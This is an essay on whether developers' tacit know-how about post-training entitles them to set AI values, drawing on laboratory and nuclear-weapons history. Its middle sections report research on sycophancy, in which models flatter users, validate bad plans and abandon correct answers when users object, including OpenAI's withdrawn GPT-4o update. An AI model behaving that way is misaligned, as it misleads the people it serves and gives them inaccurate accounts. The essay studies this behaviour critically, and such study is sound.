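# Tacit knowledge in post-training and who can set an AI model's values

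## How post-training shapes a model's values, and the argument from know-how

Post-training turns a large language model from a program that continues text into an assistant with a recognisable manner and values. "Values" here means regularities in the model's answers, such as what it refuses, how it handles moral disagreement, and how frank it is with someone about to make a mistake. Developers, meaning the companies and institutes that train models, shape these values indirectly. They choose example answers, scoring rules and training settings, then look at the resulting behaviour.

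Because post-training shapes a model's values indirectly, some argue that developers should decide what those values are. They say that knowing which training choices produce which behaviour is a skill people learn only by training models, and that developers have it while regulators, public institutes and citizens' assemblies don't. Judging this argument requires some knowledge of how the training works.

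### From continuing text to answering questions

Post-training starts with a base model, a language model trained only to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a large body of text. In *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, Lambert (2026) puts the size of that text at 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more. Nathan Lambert, who helped build the open Tülu and OLMo models at the Allen Institute for AI, uses one unfinished sentence to show the effect of post-training. Given "The president of the United States in 2006 was", Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base names George W. Bush and then goes on to the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona, while Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, stops after a two-sentence answer.

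Supervised fine-tuning comes first. Fine-tuning is further training on a much smaller, chosen set of examples, and "supervised" means that each example includes the answer the model should give. Developers collect prompts with good replies, which people or existing models have written, and continue the old next-token exercise on those alone. For a prompt $x$ and an example answer $y^\star$, training lowers the quantity

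$$-\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y^\star_t \mid x, y^\star_{<t}),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability the model assigns to each token of the answer, given the prompt and the tokens before it. In plain terms, the example answers become more likely. By Lambert's count, OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022, which set the pattern for the field, used about 10,000 such examples, and Tülu 3 used about a million two years later. The kinds of example and their proportions make up the data mix.

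Many qualities are easier to recognise than to write out, and preference comparisons exploit this. A rater, who may be a person or (more and more often) another model, sees two replies to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers then train a separate reward model $r(x,y)$ to give the winner $y_w$ a higher score than the loser $y_l$, on the assumption that

$$P(y_w \text{ beats } y_l) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big).$$

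The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so a one-point lead means a 73% chance of winning the comparison.

Reinforcement learning puts those scores to work. The model writes replies to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring replies become more likely. It maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

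The second term penalizes the model for drifting away from a reference model, normally the one that supervised fine-tuning produced, and $\beta$ sets how heavy the penalty is. Developers need it because the reward is only a stand-in for what they want. Lambert says in *Lecture 9* of his course on the subject that when a training run goes too far, the reward usually keeps climbing while the real quality of the answers peaks and then declines.

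Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains directly on the winning and losing replies, without a separate reward model. For mathematics and code, developers can replace the learned reward with a check of the final answer or a run of the tests. This doesn't work for tact or honesty, which have no answer key. In Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, Lambert and his former colleague trace the path from InstructGPT's single pipeline to the 2026 pattern, in which a laboratory trains several specialist models (more than ten for DeepSeek V4) and merges their abilities into one. Character training is post-training aimed at a model's personality, manner and values. Lambert notes in his textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that it uses the same methods for narrower goals, and that the public literature had hardly explored it by mid-2026.

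Developers alternate between training and testing. Meta took Llama 3 through six rounds of post-training, each building on the best models from the one before. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company tries out many small adjustments separately, combines them into one candidate model, and evaluates it with fixed sets of test questions, safety tests, long hands-on sessions by staff (informally "vibe checks"), and a trial on a small share of users.

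### One bad plan, followed through the steps

Suppose a user whose café is losing money plans to cash in her pension to open a second one, and asks a model to help with the announcement. The model could write a cheerful announcement, write one and mention the risk in the last line, or open by telling her that the plan looks bad and why. People disagree about which is best, and candour is hard to separate from manner. The RLHF Book, for example, gives a blunt and a warm reply to someone panicking about a presentation, and both contain roughly the same advice to practise briefly and rest. Researchers study the failure of candour as sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter and affirm the user.

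Somebody has to pick a base model before post-training starts, and base models are not blank slates. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 checkpoints (saved copies of a model at successive stages) from five model lineages. Every base model shifted its answers toward a claim the experimenters had planted in the prompt.

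The example answers are the next choice, and for advice of the café kind they may be the largest one. Someone decides who writes the model replies, whether those replies open with reassurance, and how many of them contradict the user at all. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, followed three open models through every stage. One of their tests used open-ended advice questions, posts from a forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and statements with a doubtful assumption built in. A second model judged how often the replies validated the user emotionally, avoided direct guidance or accepted the user's premise. The average rates, in per cent, were:

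| Model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Nearly all of the rise happens during supervised fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues conclude that how developers curate data probably matters more here than the preferences of human raters, which earlier work had usually blamed. The models are small, and the comparison shows at which stage the behaviour grows but does not prove which examples cause it.

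Developers who use preference comparisons choose who rates the replies, what instructions the raters follow, and where the pairs of replies come from. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) regraded three well-known collections of human comparisons. Preferred replies were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, the size of the effect varied with the collection and the rating instructions, and the largest margins often came where agreeing with the user was appropriate. So a rater told to reward supportiveness and one told to reward good financial advice would plausibly lead the model to give different café replies.

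The source of the pairs can have effects that are much harder to see. For about half of OLMo 3's preference data, the developers had a strong model (Qwen3-32B) write every preferred reply and a weak one (Qwen3-0.6B) write every rejected reply, so that the model would learn quality from the difference. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, measured how often the resulting model abandoned a correct answer when the user objected. The rate rose from 12% before preference training to 32% after it. It was 35% when they trained on the strong-and-weak pairs alone, and 0.6% when they swapped the labels so that the weak model's replies counted as preferred. The developers had chosen the two models for their difference in quality, but the pairs also changed how readily the trained model gave in, even though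 the data contained no overt example of a model doing so.

These findings don't fit together perfectly. Yang and colleagues also tested user objections on mathematical and medical questions, where OLMo 3 moved only from 60.5% to 63.8% during preference training. Blank and colleagues used multiple-choice questions and differently worded objections, which may explain part of the gap. Yao and colleagues partly reconcile the results. They find that deferring to a claim in the prompt and caving to an objection have different origins, and that caving is largely absent from base models but present in every post-trained checkpoint. Yet the base models in Yang and colleagues' objection test dropped correct answers 59% to 78% of the time. A model's candour evidently varies with how it is tested, so whoever trains for candour must also choose which measures of it to care about.

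In reinforcement learning, the central choice is the reward signal, the score that training pushes the model to increase. OpenAI combines several signals, which measure whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow its published principles, and whether users like them. Someone decides how much each signal counts. If the café owner's thumbs-up counts for a lot and the soundness of the advice for little, training favors the cheerful announcement. OpenAI described these signals after withdrawing an over-agreeable update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows that a reward model can learn an "agreement is good" rule from comparisons, and that training then increases agreement when sycophantic replies are over-represented among the high-scoring replies the starting model already tends to write.

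Developers must also choose a value for $\beta$. A lower value lets the reply to the café owner move further from what the example answers taught and toward whatever the reward model scores highly, even where its scoring is faulty. Developers must also decide when to stop training and which checkpoint to release. Lambert recalls that the OLMo 3 team released a checkpoint with better mathematics, coding and reasoning scores instead of others that did best on automated chat tests. That was a decision about the model's manner, even if nobody meant it as one.

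The last set of choices is about how to evaluate the model. Mathematics and coding questions will not detect a change in candour, and users in a trial may prefer the friendlier model. Someone has to write test cases that contain bad plans, decide what a good reply looks like, and decide how bad a result must be to block a release.

### Stating values, training them in, and checking

People conflate three activities when they talk about "setting" a model's values. Stating the values means writing down how the model should behave, as OpenAI does in its Model Spec and Anthropic does in its constitution for Claude. For example, a statement might require the model to tell a user once, plainly, that a plan is likely to fail, and then to help. Training the values in means choosing data, rewards and settings so that the model actually responds this way. Checking them means giving the finished model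 many such plans and reading its replies.

Success at one does not guarantee success at the others. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when OpenAI released the update that it later withdrew, and the company concluded that "stating our goals isn't enough on its own". Lambert notes that it is also unknown how much effort a developer puts into making a model follow its document. A company that works hard to implement a mediocre specification can get very different results from one that barely follows an excellent specification.

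The argument from know-how concerns the middle activity, training values in. Explicit knowledge is knowledge that people can write down, store and pass to someone who never met its author. Tacit knowledge, such as how to knead dough or recognise a face, has not been or cannot be passed on in words, formulas or diagrams alone. It divides into finer kinds according to whether it could be written down. The argument is about "craft knowledge", which here means knowing from experience which post-training choices produce which changes in a model's behaviour.

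### The argument in six steps

Practitioners mostly assert pieces of the argument in passing, so the following is a reconstruction.

1. Setting a model's values well requires foreseeing which training choices will produce which behaviour.
2. That foresight is tacit.
3. Tacit knowledge passes from one person to another only through practice.
4. Only developers have the practice.
5. Therefore developers have an intrinsic advantage in setting AI values.
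6. Therefore developers should decide what those values are.

The nearest thing to testimony for steps 2 to 4 is Lambert's explanation, in Interconnects, of why he finds it hard to advise companies and non-profits on post-training. He doesn't see how he could help without spending twenty hours a week on the details of their recipe, and he adds that even a fully documented recipe is hard to modify and study. He makes a similar point in Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, where he compares post-training to Formula 1. Teams arrive with a new chassis and engine and then find most of their speed through a season of adjustments, much as post-training teams get more performance out of a fixed base model. Lambert does not conclude that developers should choose everyone's values.

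Step 5 depends heavily on the word "intrinsic". An advantage is intrinsic if it comes from the nature of the knowledge and would survive full disclosure, and contingent if it comes from secrecy, money or access and would end if developers shared their information and resources. If a developer published its data, code, training logs and internal notes, and a government gave a public institute the computers to use them, any lead that vanished would have been contingent. A lead that lasted until the institute had trained a few models of its own is harder to classify, but by these definitions it is also contingent, because access to practice ended it.

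Contingent advantages are easy to find. OpenAI holds its own users' ratings of ChatGPT's answers. By Lambert's figures, the full reinforcement-learning run for Olmo 3.1, an open model of moderate size, used 224 processors for about 28 days. Yang and colleagues could trace sycophancy stage by stage only because the developers of the three models had released the intermediate checkpoints and most of the training data. Step 5 concerns whether any advantage remains once all of this is shared.

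The most useful evidence for step 1 would be cases where a sensible-looking choice shifted a value that nobody was trying to change, along with evidence on whether repeated trials and good testing can replace foresight. Step 2 could be tested by giving experienced post-trainers and newcomers the same written description of a training run and comparing how well they predict the resulting behaviour. A written rule that predicted as well as the experienced post-trainers would count against step 2. Blank and colleagues provide a small example of such a rule. Across 15 models that they trained, the logarithm of the ratio of the preferred writer's rate of caving to the rejected writer's rate accounted for 76% of the variation in the trained model's own rate.

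Step 3 is a general claim about skill, so evidence can come from outside AI, from laboratories that tried to repeat one another's delicate experiments and from states that tried to build weapons by following documents. Step 4 depends on who does post-training now and how far outsiders get with published recipes. Where outsiders fell short, their attempts can also help show whether they lacked computers and data or something that no amount of either would have supplied, which bears on step 5.

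Step 6 is an inference from what developers are able to do to what they are entitled to decide for other people. No experiment can settle it, because it requires a moral and political argument about expertise, consent and accountability.

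## What laboratory studies found about skills that papers leave out

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist and philosopher, who wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (reissued in 2009) that "we can know more than we can tell". His standard example, which he discusses at length in *Tacit Knowing* (1962), is a cyclist who keeps her balance without being able to say how, and who may even have a wrong theory of how she does it. He thought intellectual skills had the same structure. Medical students learn lists of symptoms from textbooks, but they can't diagnose anyone until they have practised at the bedside. People recognise a friend's face at a glance, but any description they gave would fit millions of other faces.

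Polanyi also cites an experiment in which psychologists briefly showed volunteers a series of nonsense syllables and followed certain ones with an electric shock. The volunteers soon began to anticipate the shocks, but when asked which syllables came before them, they named the wrong ones. Post-trainers claim a similar ability. One who can sense that a data mix will make a model preachy, but can't say why, would be in much the same position as the volunteers.

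Polanyi thought tacit knowledge could be made partly explicit. Studies of movement can identify some of the muscular acts in a skill, and people could easily observe the cues in experiments like the one with the syllables once someone had identified them. He added that such analysis is always incomplete, because the learner still has to find the knack of putting the pieces together. He also held that all knowledge, even understanding a sentence, rests on tacit knowing. If so, what regulators and citizens know rests on it as much as what developers know, and tacitness alone gives nobody an advantage. The argument from know-how therefore depends on a narrower claim, that post-training involves specific knowledge that outsiders lack and can't get by reading. Sociologists have looked for knowledge of this kind in physics laboratories.

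### A laser that nobody built from the literature

In *The TEA Set* (1974), Harry Collins, a sociologist then at the University of Bath, followed the spread of a new gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had first operated in early 1968 and announced in 1970. The TEA laser (for "transversely excited atmospheric pressure") worked at much higher gas pressure than its predecessors, and the difficulty was getting an even electrical discharge through the gas instead of an arc. The equipment was inexpensive, at £500 to £2,000, and someone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

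In the summer of 1971 Collins located seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. He interviewed their members, and later those of the five North American laboratories from which the technique had reached Britain. Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even with preprints and internal reports, though several had tried. Apart from the inventors, the laboratories learned through visits, phone calls or staff exchanges with a laboratory that already had a working laser. Twice, people told him of failed attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built one. An outside body could face the same problem if it relies on a consultant who has read every published training recipe but never trained a model.

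Contact often failed too, at least at first, because the teachers didn't fully understand the device. One successful laser depended on the inductance of its transformer, which people at the time thought insignificant. In another case, a laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they needed very precise machining. One group found this impossible, and Collins estimates that it needlessly lost perhaps six months and £2,000. Meanwhile, another British group built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape from templates, and an American group built one with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

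Some of the difficulty was secrecy. The early articles mostly served to claim priority, and competing laboratories would answer a visitor's questions without volunteering anything. One scientist said that he had told "nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". Collins admits that he picked a case that suited his thesis, a new field with visible apparatus, and that he couldn't rule out someone building the laser from published sources or reinventing it. A British and a French laboratory had been no more than six months behind the inventors with an improved version. By the time he wrote, a much fuller article had appeared, with scale drawings and part numbers, and an American university laboratory was trying to follow it (after phoning the authors to check the tolerances). The study is good evidence that laboratories normally learned to build the laser through personal contact in the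 first few years, but weaker evidence about why, since it can't cleanly separate what the papers could not convey from what their authors chose to withhold.

### Twenty years of low readings in sapphire

Collins later found a case in which the people with the skill were actively trying to pass it on. Physicists who build detectors for gravitational waves wanted mirrors made of a material that rings for a long time when struck, because such mirrors add less noise to the signal. They measure this property by the quality factor, $Q$. If a crystal vibrates $f$ times a second, the size of the vibration falls as

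$$A(t) = A_0\, e^{-\pi f t/Q},$$

so a higher $Q$ means slower decay.

Vladimir Braginsky's team at Moscow State University had reported values of up to $4 \times 10^8$ for sapphire at room temperature. According to Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, nobody in the West matched these measurements for about 20 years. Groups at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow tried, but before the summer of 1999 nobody outside Moscow got above about $5 \times 10^7$. The crystals vibrated around 40,000 times a second. At that frequency, according to the formula, the ringing takes about 37 minutes to fall to half its size at the Moscow value, and less than five minutes at the best Western value.

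To measure $Q$, the experimenter hangs a small sapphire cylinder in a loop of thread, pumps the air out of the chamber, sets the crystal vibrating with an electric field, and tracks the decay of the vibration with a laser. Energy leaks away through the thread, its clamp and the remaining air, and every leak makes the reading too low. Little besides a faulty instrument or cheating can make it too high. The poor Western results therefore suggested a problem with technique. Some physicists wondered whether the Russians had special crystals, but the Cold War had left few personal ties that could help them find out.

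In the summer of 1998 members of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow, and soon afterwards a Moscow physicist, whom Collins calls Checkhov, worked in Glasgow for a week. Neither visit produced a high reading. Checkhov left a piece of sapphire behind, and the Glasgow group worked on it for three weeks with 20 different suspensions, but never got a reading above about $2 \times 10^7$. When they emailed him, he checked the Moscow notebooks and replied that this piece was not as good as he had told them.

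The Glasgow group still believed Checkhov after that reply, which an outsider might have taken for an excuse, although they had never seen a high value measured anywhere. Their leader told Collins that they trusted him because they had worked beside him. Checkhov would say that a certain change would make the reading worse, and when they made the change, it did. People can check an expert's predictions in this way before they have any of the expertise themselves. Because the group trusted him, they carried on through months of failure that would otherwise have been a good reason to stop.

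Checkhov came back in the summer of 1999 with another piece of sapphire. In mid-June, after another week of work, the Glasgow group measured a $Q$ above $10^8$, the first time anyone in the West had done so. A sample of American-grown sapphire gave a similar result, which showed that the crystal did not have to be Russian. A member of the group then repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

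Much of what the Glasgow group had learned was patience. They used to accept a value once several runs agreed, but Checkhov would keep making tiny changes for days. He also made each attempt easier. In exploratory runs he settled for a poorer vacuum, which halved the pumping time of two and a half hours, and he hung the crystal on a very short thread, which was less likely to vibrate in step with it. He used fine Chinese silk where Glasgow had used steel piano wire. The thread also needed grease, but nobody could describe the right amount. Checkhov sometimes applied it by running the silk across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. The Glasgow group later found that only some people have suitable skin, and they recorded a switch "from George-grease back to Fred-grease" in their notebook.

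Part of this had been in print for years, but publication had not been enough. A book by the Moscow group recommended a fatty film, such as pork fat, where the thread touches the crystal, and one of its diagrams showed a very short thread, which a reader could easily take as schematic. The gap of two decades closed after about three weeks of shared work spread over a year, and in July 1999 an Australian group briefly reported matching the Russian results independently, with a tungsten wire. Moscow's lead was real and lasted a long time, but access to the people and their practice ended it, so it was contingent in the sense that matters for the argument from know-how.

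### Five kinds of tacit knowledge, tried on a training run

Collins uses the sapphire case to distinguish five kinds of knowledge that scientists pass to each other through personal contact. The hypothetical example below shows what each might look like in post-training. Suppose a developer trains a model that tells the café owner plainly that her plan looks bad, then publishes a description of the training. A public institute follows the description but ends up with a model that flatters her.

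*Concealed knowledge* is knowledge that people withhold on purpose or that a journal has no room to print, and disclosing it fully solves the problem. The developer might have paid financial advisers to write the example answers and left this out to stay ahead of its rivals.

*Mismatched salience* arises because a difficult experiment has an indefinite number of variables, and the two sides pay attention to different ones. Suppose the developer's software contains an old filter that deletes every example reply with an exclamation mark. Somebody added it years ago to remove advertising copy, but it also removes most of the cheerleading. Nobody mentions the filter, because nobody connects it with candour, and the institute doesn't know to ask. Even an honest written account of the training would probably omit it. Releasing the code and the filtered data would give the institute the benefit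 of the filter even if no one had noticed that it mattered.

People convey *ostensive knowledge* by pointing, demonstrating or letting someone feel the thing. The right amount of grease is an example. In the hypothetical case, the raters have instructions to reward replies that are "frank without being cold", and they learned what this means by going through fifty transcripts with a senior colleague. The instructions alone won't convey that meaning, but the transcripts with her marks and comments probably convey most of it. Post-training has an advantage over physics here because she is pointing at text, which anyone can copy exactly.

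With *unrecognised knowledge*, an experimenter does something the right way without realising that it matters, and a visitor unknowingly picks up the habit. For example, the developer may always have used one particular model to write its preferred replies because it is cheap, and that model happens to keep its position when users object. The institute uses a different model. OLMo 3's strong-and-weak preference pairs are a real case of the same thing in reverse. A full release would let the institute copy the helpful habit without understanding it, as a visitor would, but the institute still wouldn't know what to preserve when it moves to another base model or language.

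Collins's last kind is *uncognised or uncognisable knowledge*, such as the ability to form acceptable sentences in one's native language. People pick it up by immersion and cannot say how they do it. Collins leaves open whether science will one day explain such abilities, and he saw none of this kind pass between Moscow and Glasgow, since both groups already shared the language of physics. In the hypothetical laboratory, an engineer reads two hundred replies from a half-trained model and correctly remarks that it is turning condescending, weeks before any test shows it, but she can't say what she noticed. Releasing files would not pass on her sense of tone, but the institute's staff should already have much of it, because much of it comes from a lifetime among people who speak the language. They lack her ability to connect the tone with a choice someone made three weeks earlier, which she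 presumably learned from watching many training runs.

So full disclosure would deal with more of the problem in post-training than it did in physics, provided that it included code, data and logs as well as a paper. Using that material would still be hard, because the exclamation-mark filter would be one line among many thousands, and the institute would have to suspect it before testing it. It would help a little if developers did what Collins proposes for experimenters, which is to report how difficult the work was, including how many months and failed attempts came before the first success and how many attempts a result still takes. If the institute knew that the developer had thrown away forty candid models before getting a good one, it would not read much into its own third failure.

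### How a difficult procedure becomes routine

The same article describes four ways an esoteric procedure stops being esoteric. In the first, people talk and visit each other until what was obvious to one side becomes obvious to the other. This resolves problems of concealed knowledge, mismatched salience and ostensive knowledge.

The second route is scientific progress, which identifies unrecognised factors so that people can write them down. Post-training already has a small example in Blank and colleagues' rule, which predicts caving from the two models that write the replies. Before that work, a team might have avoided caving by habit or luck, but now it can measure both models first.

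The third route is for more people to acquire the skills while they remain tacit. An engineer who changes employers, for example, takes her skills with her. This weakens the claim that only developers have these skills, but it does little for an outside body that no such engineer joins.

The fourth route is to package the procedure so that users no longer need the skill, as firms had begun to do when they sold finished TEA lasers. Software is well suited to this. For example, direct preference optimisation leaves a team with one fewer model to train and monitor. But a package can also hide choices. An institute that accepted every default setting might train a competent model without knowing which default had made it agreeable.

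Collins also gives a reason to think that tacit knowledge won't run out. As long as a science keeps developing, new experiments will go through a stage in which nobody fully understands them, and some of the skill will pass only from person to person. This is probably the strongest argument for a lasting advantage in post-training, where methods have changed a good deal since 2022. By the time outsiders have mastered one method, the leading developers may be using another. But this lead also depends on access, because it comes from reaching new methods first and would shrink if outsiders could work alongside the developers from the start.

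### Whether any of the skill is in the body

By 2010 Collins had decided that his earlier writings had conflated three different kinds of tacit knowledge. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, he defines "relational" tacit knowledge as what people could describe if someone made the effort, and "somatic" tacit knowledge as what people can do with their bodies but can't explain, such as balancing on a bicycle. "Collective" tacit knowledge depends on taking part in the life of a society.

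Collins wrote in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to two reviewers of the book, that relational knowledge is tacit "for no deep reason". It goes unsaid because someone is keeping a secret or doesn't realise what the other person needs to hear. He now thinks a lot of what the TEA laser builders knew was of this sort. He also points out that, until someone spells it out, relational knowledge looks and feels just like the other kinds, and a learner still needs contact with the person who has it. So even if an experienced post-trainer sincerely reports that the work can't be explained and that one has to do it, we may not be able to tell from the report whether the knowledge is impossible to write down or just hasn't been written down.

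Post-training seems to involve almost no somatic knowledge. People write code, choose settings, and read charts and replies, and they handle nothing like the clamp or the greased thread. Spotting a problem in a training curve at a glance is a perceptual skill, but it is more like Polanyi's example of recognizing faces than like cycling, and the person who spots the problem can send someone else the curve as a file with a comment. Collins also holds that people could, in principle, make even bodily skill explicit.

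Collins makes the opposite claim about collective knowledge, which he thinks nobody can make explicit in the foreseeable future. In his example, a machine can do much of a master baker's work but cannot judge how far a loaf may depart from the ideal and still be acceptable, because the people who eat the bread set that standard. The parallel in post-training would be judging whether a frank reply to the café owner counts as considerate or rude. Developers need this knowledge, but they share it with almost everyone who grew up in the same society, and users from another society may well know its standards better than the developers do. So if Collins is right, developers have the least claim to special expertise in the one kind of knowledge that nobody can yet write down.

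Post-trainers may form a small society with shared standards for what counts as a healthy run or a promising result. The 1974 study described laser builders in similar terms, as members of a small scientific culture. If so, newcomers to post-training must join the culture to learn its standards, but that wouldn't mean that only companies can admit them.

Philosophers dispute Collins's categories. *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge* objects that Collins mistakes a claim about what understanding logically requires for a factual claim about what groups possess. Lynch (2013), in *At the margins of tacit knowledge*, thinks Collins passes too quickly over relational tacit knowledge, where secrets make the line between tacit and explicit hard to draw. Lynch's point applies to companies with commercial reasons for silence, because an outsider often cannot know whether a developer is unable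 or unwilling to explain a choice.

### Beginners at the laboratory bench

All of this evidence comes from small numbers of expert physicists. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, used a randomised trial to test whether language models help beginners acquire laboratory skills that biologists usually learn from a mentor. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked for up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together model the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no protocols and no teacher. The trial randomly assigned 76 of them to a group that could use the internet without language models, and 77 to a group that could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

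Four people with models (5.2%) and five without them (6.6%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, not a meaningful difference. So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% and 19%, and they calculated that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that models raised success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4 (range 0.74 to 2.62).

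Other results are more directly about tacit knowledge, but they are mixed. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, and Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstrations may convey sterile technique and the look of healthy cells better than text does. This fits Collins's idea of ostensive knowledge. Yet 55% of the people with only the internet succeeded at growing cells, a task the researchers had expected to be hard because it traditionally depends on a mentor. No group had a human teacher, so the trial didn't measure how much a teacher would have helped.

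The trial provides little evidence about work done entirely in software. In a lab, a beginner has to carry out a model's instructions by hand, then describe or photograph the result to get more help. In post-training, the model can write the code and read the results directly, because they are text and numbers. A newcomer could still miss the model's mistakes. In a task that required choosing the right DNA fragments and materials, the models often gave wrong answers, and the researchers suspect that novices lacked the background to notice the errors. A newcomer to post-training could accept a bad reward signal for the same reason, although she could train a small model on it and read the replies before committing to a larger run.

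## What the history of weapons programmes shows

Nuclear weapons programmes help to show whether a determined outsider can manage without the people who already have the skill. A laboratory that fails to repeat another's measurement can study something else, but governments that wanted nuclear weapons did not give up so easily, and several put thousands of people to work with whatever documents they could get.

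Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, of the University of Edinburgh, argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995) that tacit knowledge is crucial to developing nuclear weapons. They drew on the history of how states got the bomb and on interviews with American designers.

### From documents to working bombs

The article, which MacKenzie (1996) reprinted in *Knowing Machines*, starts its history with the original American effort to build an atomic bomb. By early 1943 physicists had essentially worked out the idea of the bomb. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos because he thought the bomb would be easy to build once there was enough plutonium. The first plans provided for 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years later the technical staff numbered about 3,000,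 largely because the physicists had underestimated the engineering.

The Soviet Union then tried to copy the result from documents alone. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed diagram and description of the bomb the United States was about to test. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design work, thought copying it would be safer than finishing his team's own design. He asked for 70 people but eventually needed many times that number. By his account, his staff still had to do all the same calculations and experiments.

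Britain had documents and more than twenty scientists who had worked at Los Alamos. After the war, some of them helped to write a manual from memory, since they had left their written records behind under an agreement with the Americans. They could list the parts of the bomb and explain how it worked. But they had worked on only some of the laboratory's tasks, and knowing what a finished part should be like was not enough to make it. Early plans had allowed for fewer than 400 staff for reactors and weapons together, but by the start of 1952 the programme had more than 5,000, not counting industrial workers. The team also changed the central design twice, so it never produced the copy it had set out to make.

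The dates that MacKenzie and Spinardi collected give these approximate intervals:

| Country | Years from start to first atomic test | Years from there to first hydrogen bomb test | Significant contact with an earlier successful team | Tried to copy an earlier design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3 | 7 | No | No |
| Soviet Union | 4 | 4 | No | Yes |
| Britain | 5 | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| France | 5 | 8 | No | No evidence of it |
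| China | 9 | 3 | No | No |

No later country built its first bomb as quickly as the United States, even though each knew it could be done. But these times don't measure the difficulty of design alone, because each country also had to produce its own fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that sustains the chain reaction. The times also depended on priorities. Britain took longer than the Soviet Union despite having Los Alamos veterans, partly because other government bodies were slow to release skilled staff, while Stalin gave his programme enormous priority. Most later countries then went from a first bomb to a hydrogen bomb faster than the Americans had, which suggests that tacit knowledge was a bigger obstacle to building the first bomb than to building the hydrogen bomb.

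MacKenzie and Spinardi also point out that, as far as they could tell, every country after the United States succeeded in its first test. This is awkward for their case, because we would expect more early failures if a group needed the craft of an earlier team. Their evidence better supports a weaker claim, that groups given a detailed description still had to do most of the work. Pakistan reportedly received a proven Chinese design and still needed several years to master part of it.

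Buying equipment didn't solve the problem either. Iraq acquired advanced machinery, relevant computer programs and a thorough collection of published research, but in 1991, after some fifteen years of effort, it still had no finished weapon. MacKenzie and Spinardi attribute this partly to a shortage of skilled people. But an Israeli air raid in 1981 had also left unusable a reactor that may have been central to the plan, and experts disagree about how close Iraq was to a weapon. We therefore can't tell from this case how much the shortage of skill mattered by itself.

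The countries that succeeded usually trained their own people. Carrigan found in *Learning to build the bomb* (2007) that they almost never recruited foreigners for significant work, but often sent young scientists to civilian laboratories abroad and brought them home. Five heads of South African laboratories, for example, had trained at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. Programmes also learned from accidents. Iranian engineers lost a number of centrifuges, machines that spin at great speed to enrich uranium, before they worked out that technicians had unbalanced them by handling the parts without gloves. The omission resembles Collins's mismatched salience, but the engineers did not need someone from an experienced team to point it out. They found it by trial and error, which probably set them back a few weeks.

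### What the designers could not reduce to rules

MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of the American weapons laboratories, who had far more explicit knowledge than any of these newcomers. The interviews kept to unclassified matters. By the late 1980s the designers had computer programs, which they called codes, of 100,000 to a million lines, but they said the codes left out major pieces of physics. Before using a new code, they adjusted it until it reproduced the results of earlier tests. They considered a prediction of a bomb's energy release "pretty good" if it came within 25 per cent, and sometimes a code gave the right answer without anyone knowing why.

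Designers relied on judgement to decide which parts of a code to trust and whether a small change would matter. One tried to put all of this into a classified textbook but couldn't, because the subject was "too dynamic". His attempt is closer to a real test of whether the knowledge can be written down than a general remark that a craft is hard to explain, because he tried to do it for readers with full security clearance. But it was only one attempt, and a textbook on a changing subject might be possible with frequent new editions.

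New weapons designers learned the work beside senior designers, who also reviewed their proposals. One designer told the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson that perhaps one proposal in twenty got onto the schedule for a full test. No design reached production on one person's opinion, so the judgement was partly collective. A designer who left would have taken an important part of the skill with her, but she would have lost the colleagues who caught her mistakes.

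Designers relied so heavily on judgement partly because they could test so little. Nuclear tests cost a lot and attracted political opposition. Instruments inside the bomb would have stopped it working, and the explosion destroyed those nearby, so the results often combined the effects of many processes. Several different models could fit the same result, and some might have been badly wrong in other circumstances. Even so, between 10 and 30 per cent of American tests served mainly to improve understanding of the physics rather than to try out a particular weapon.

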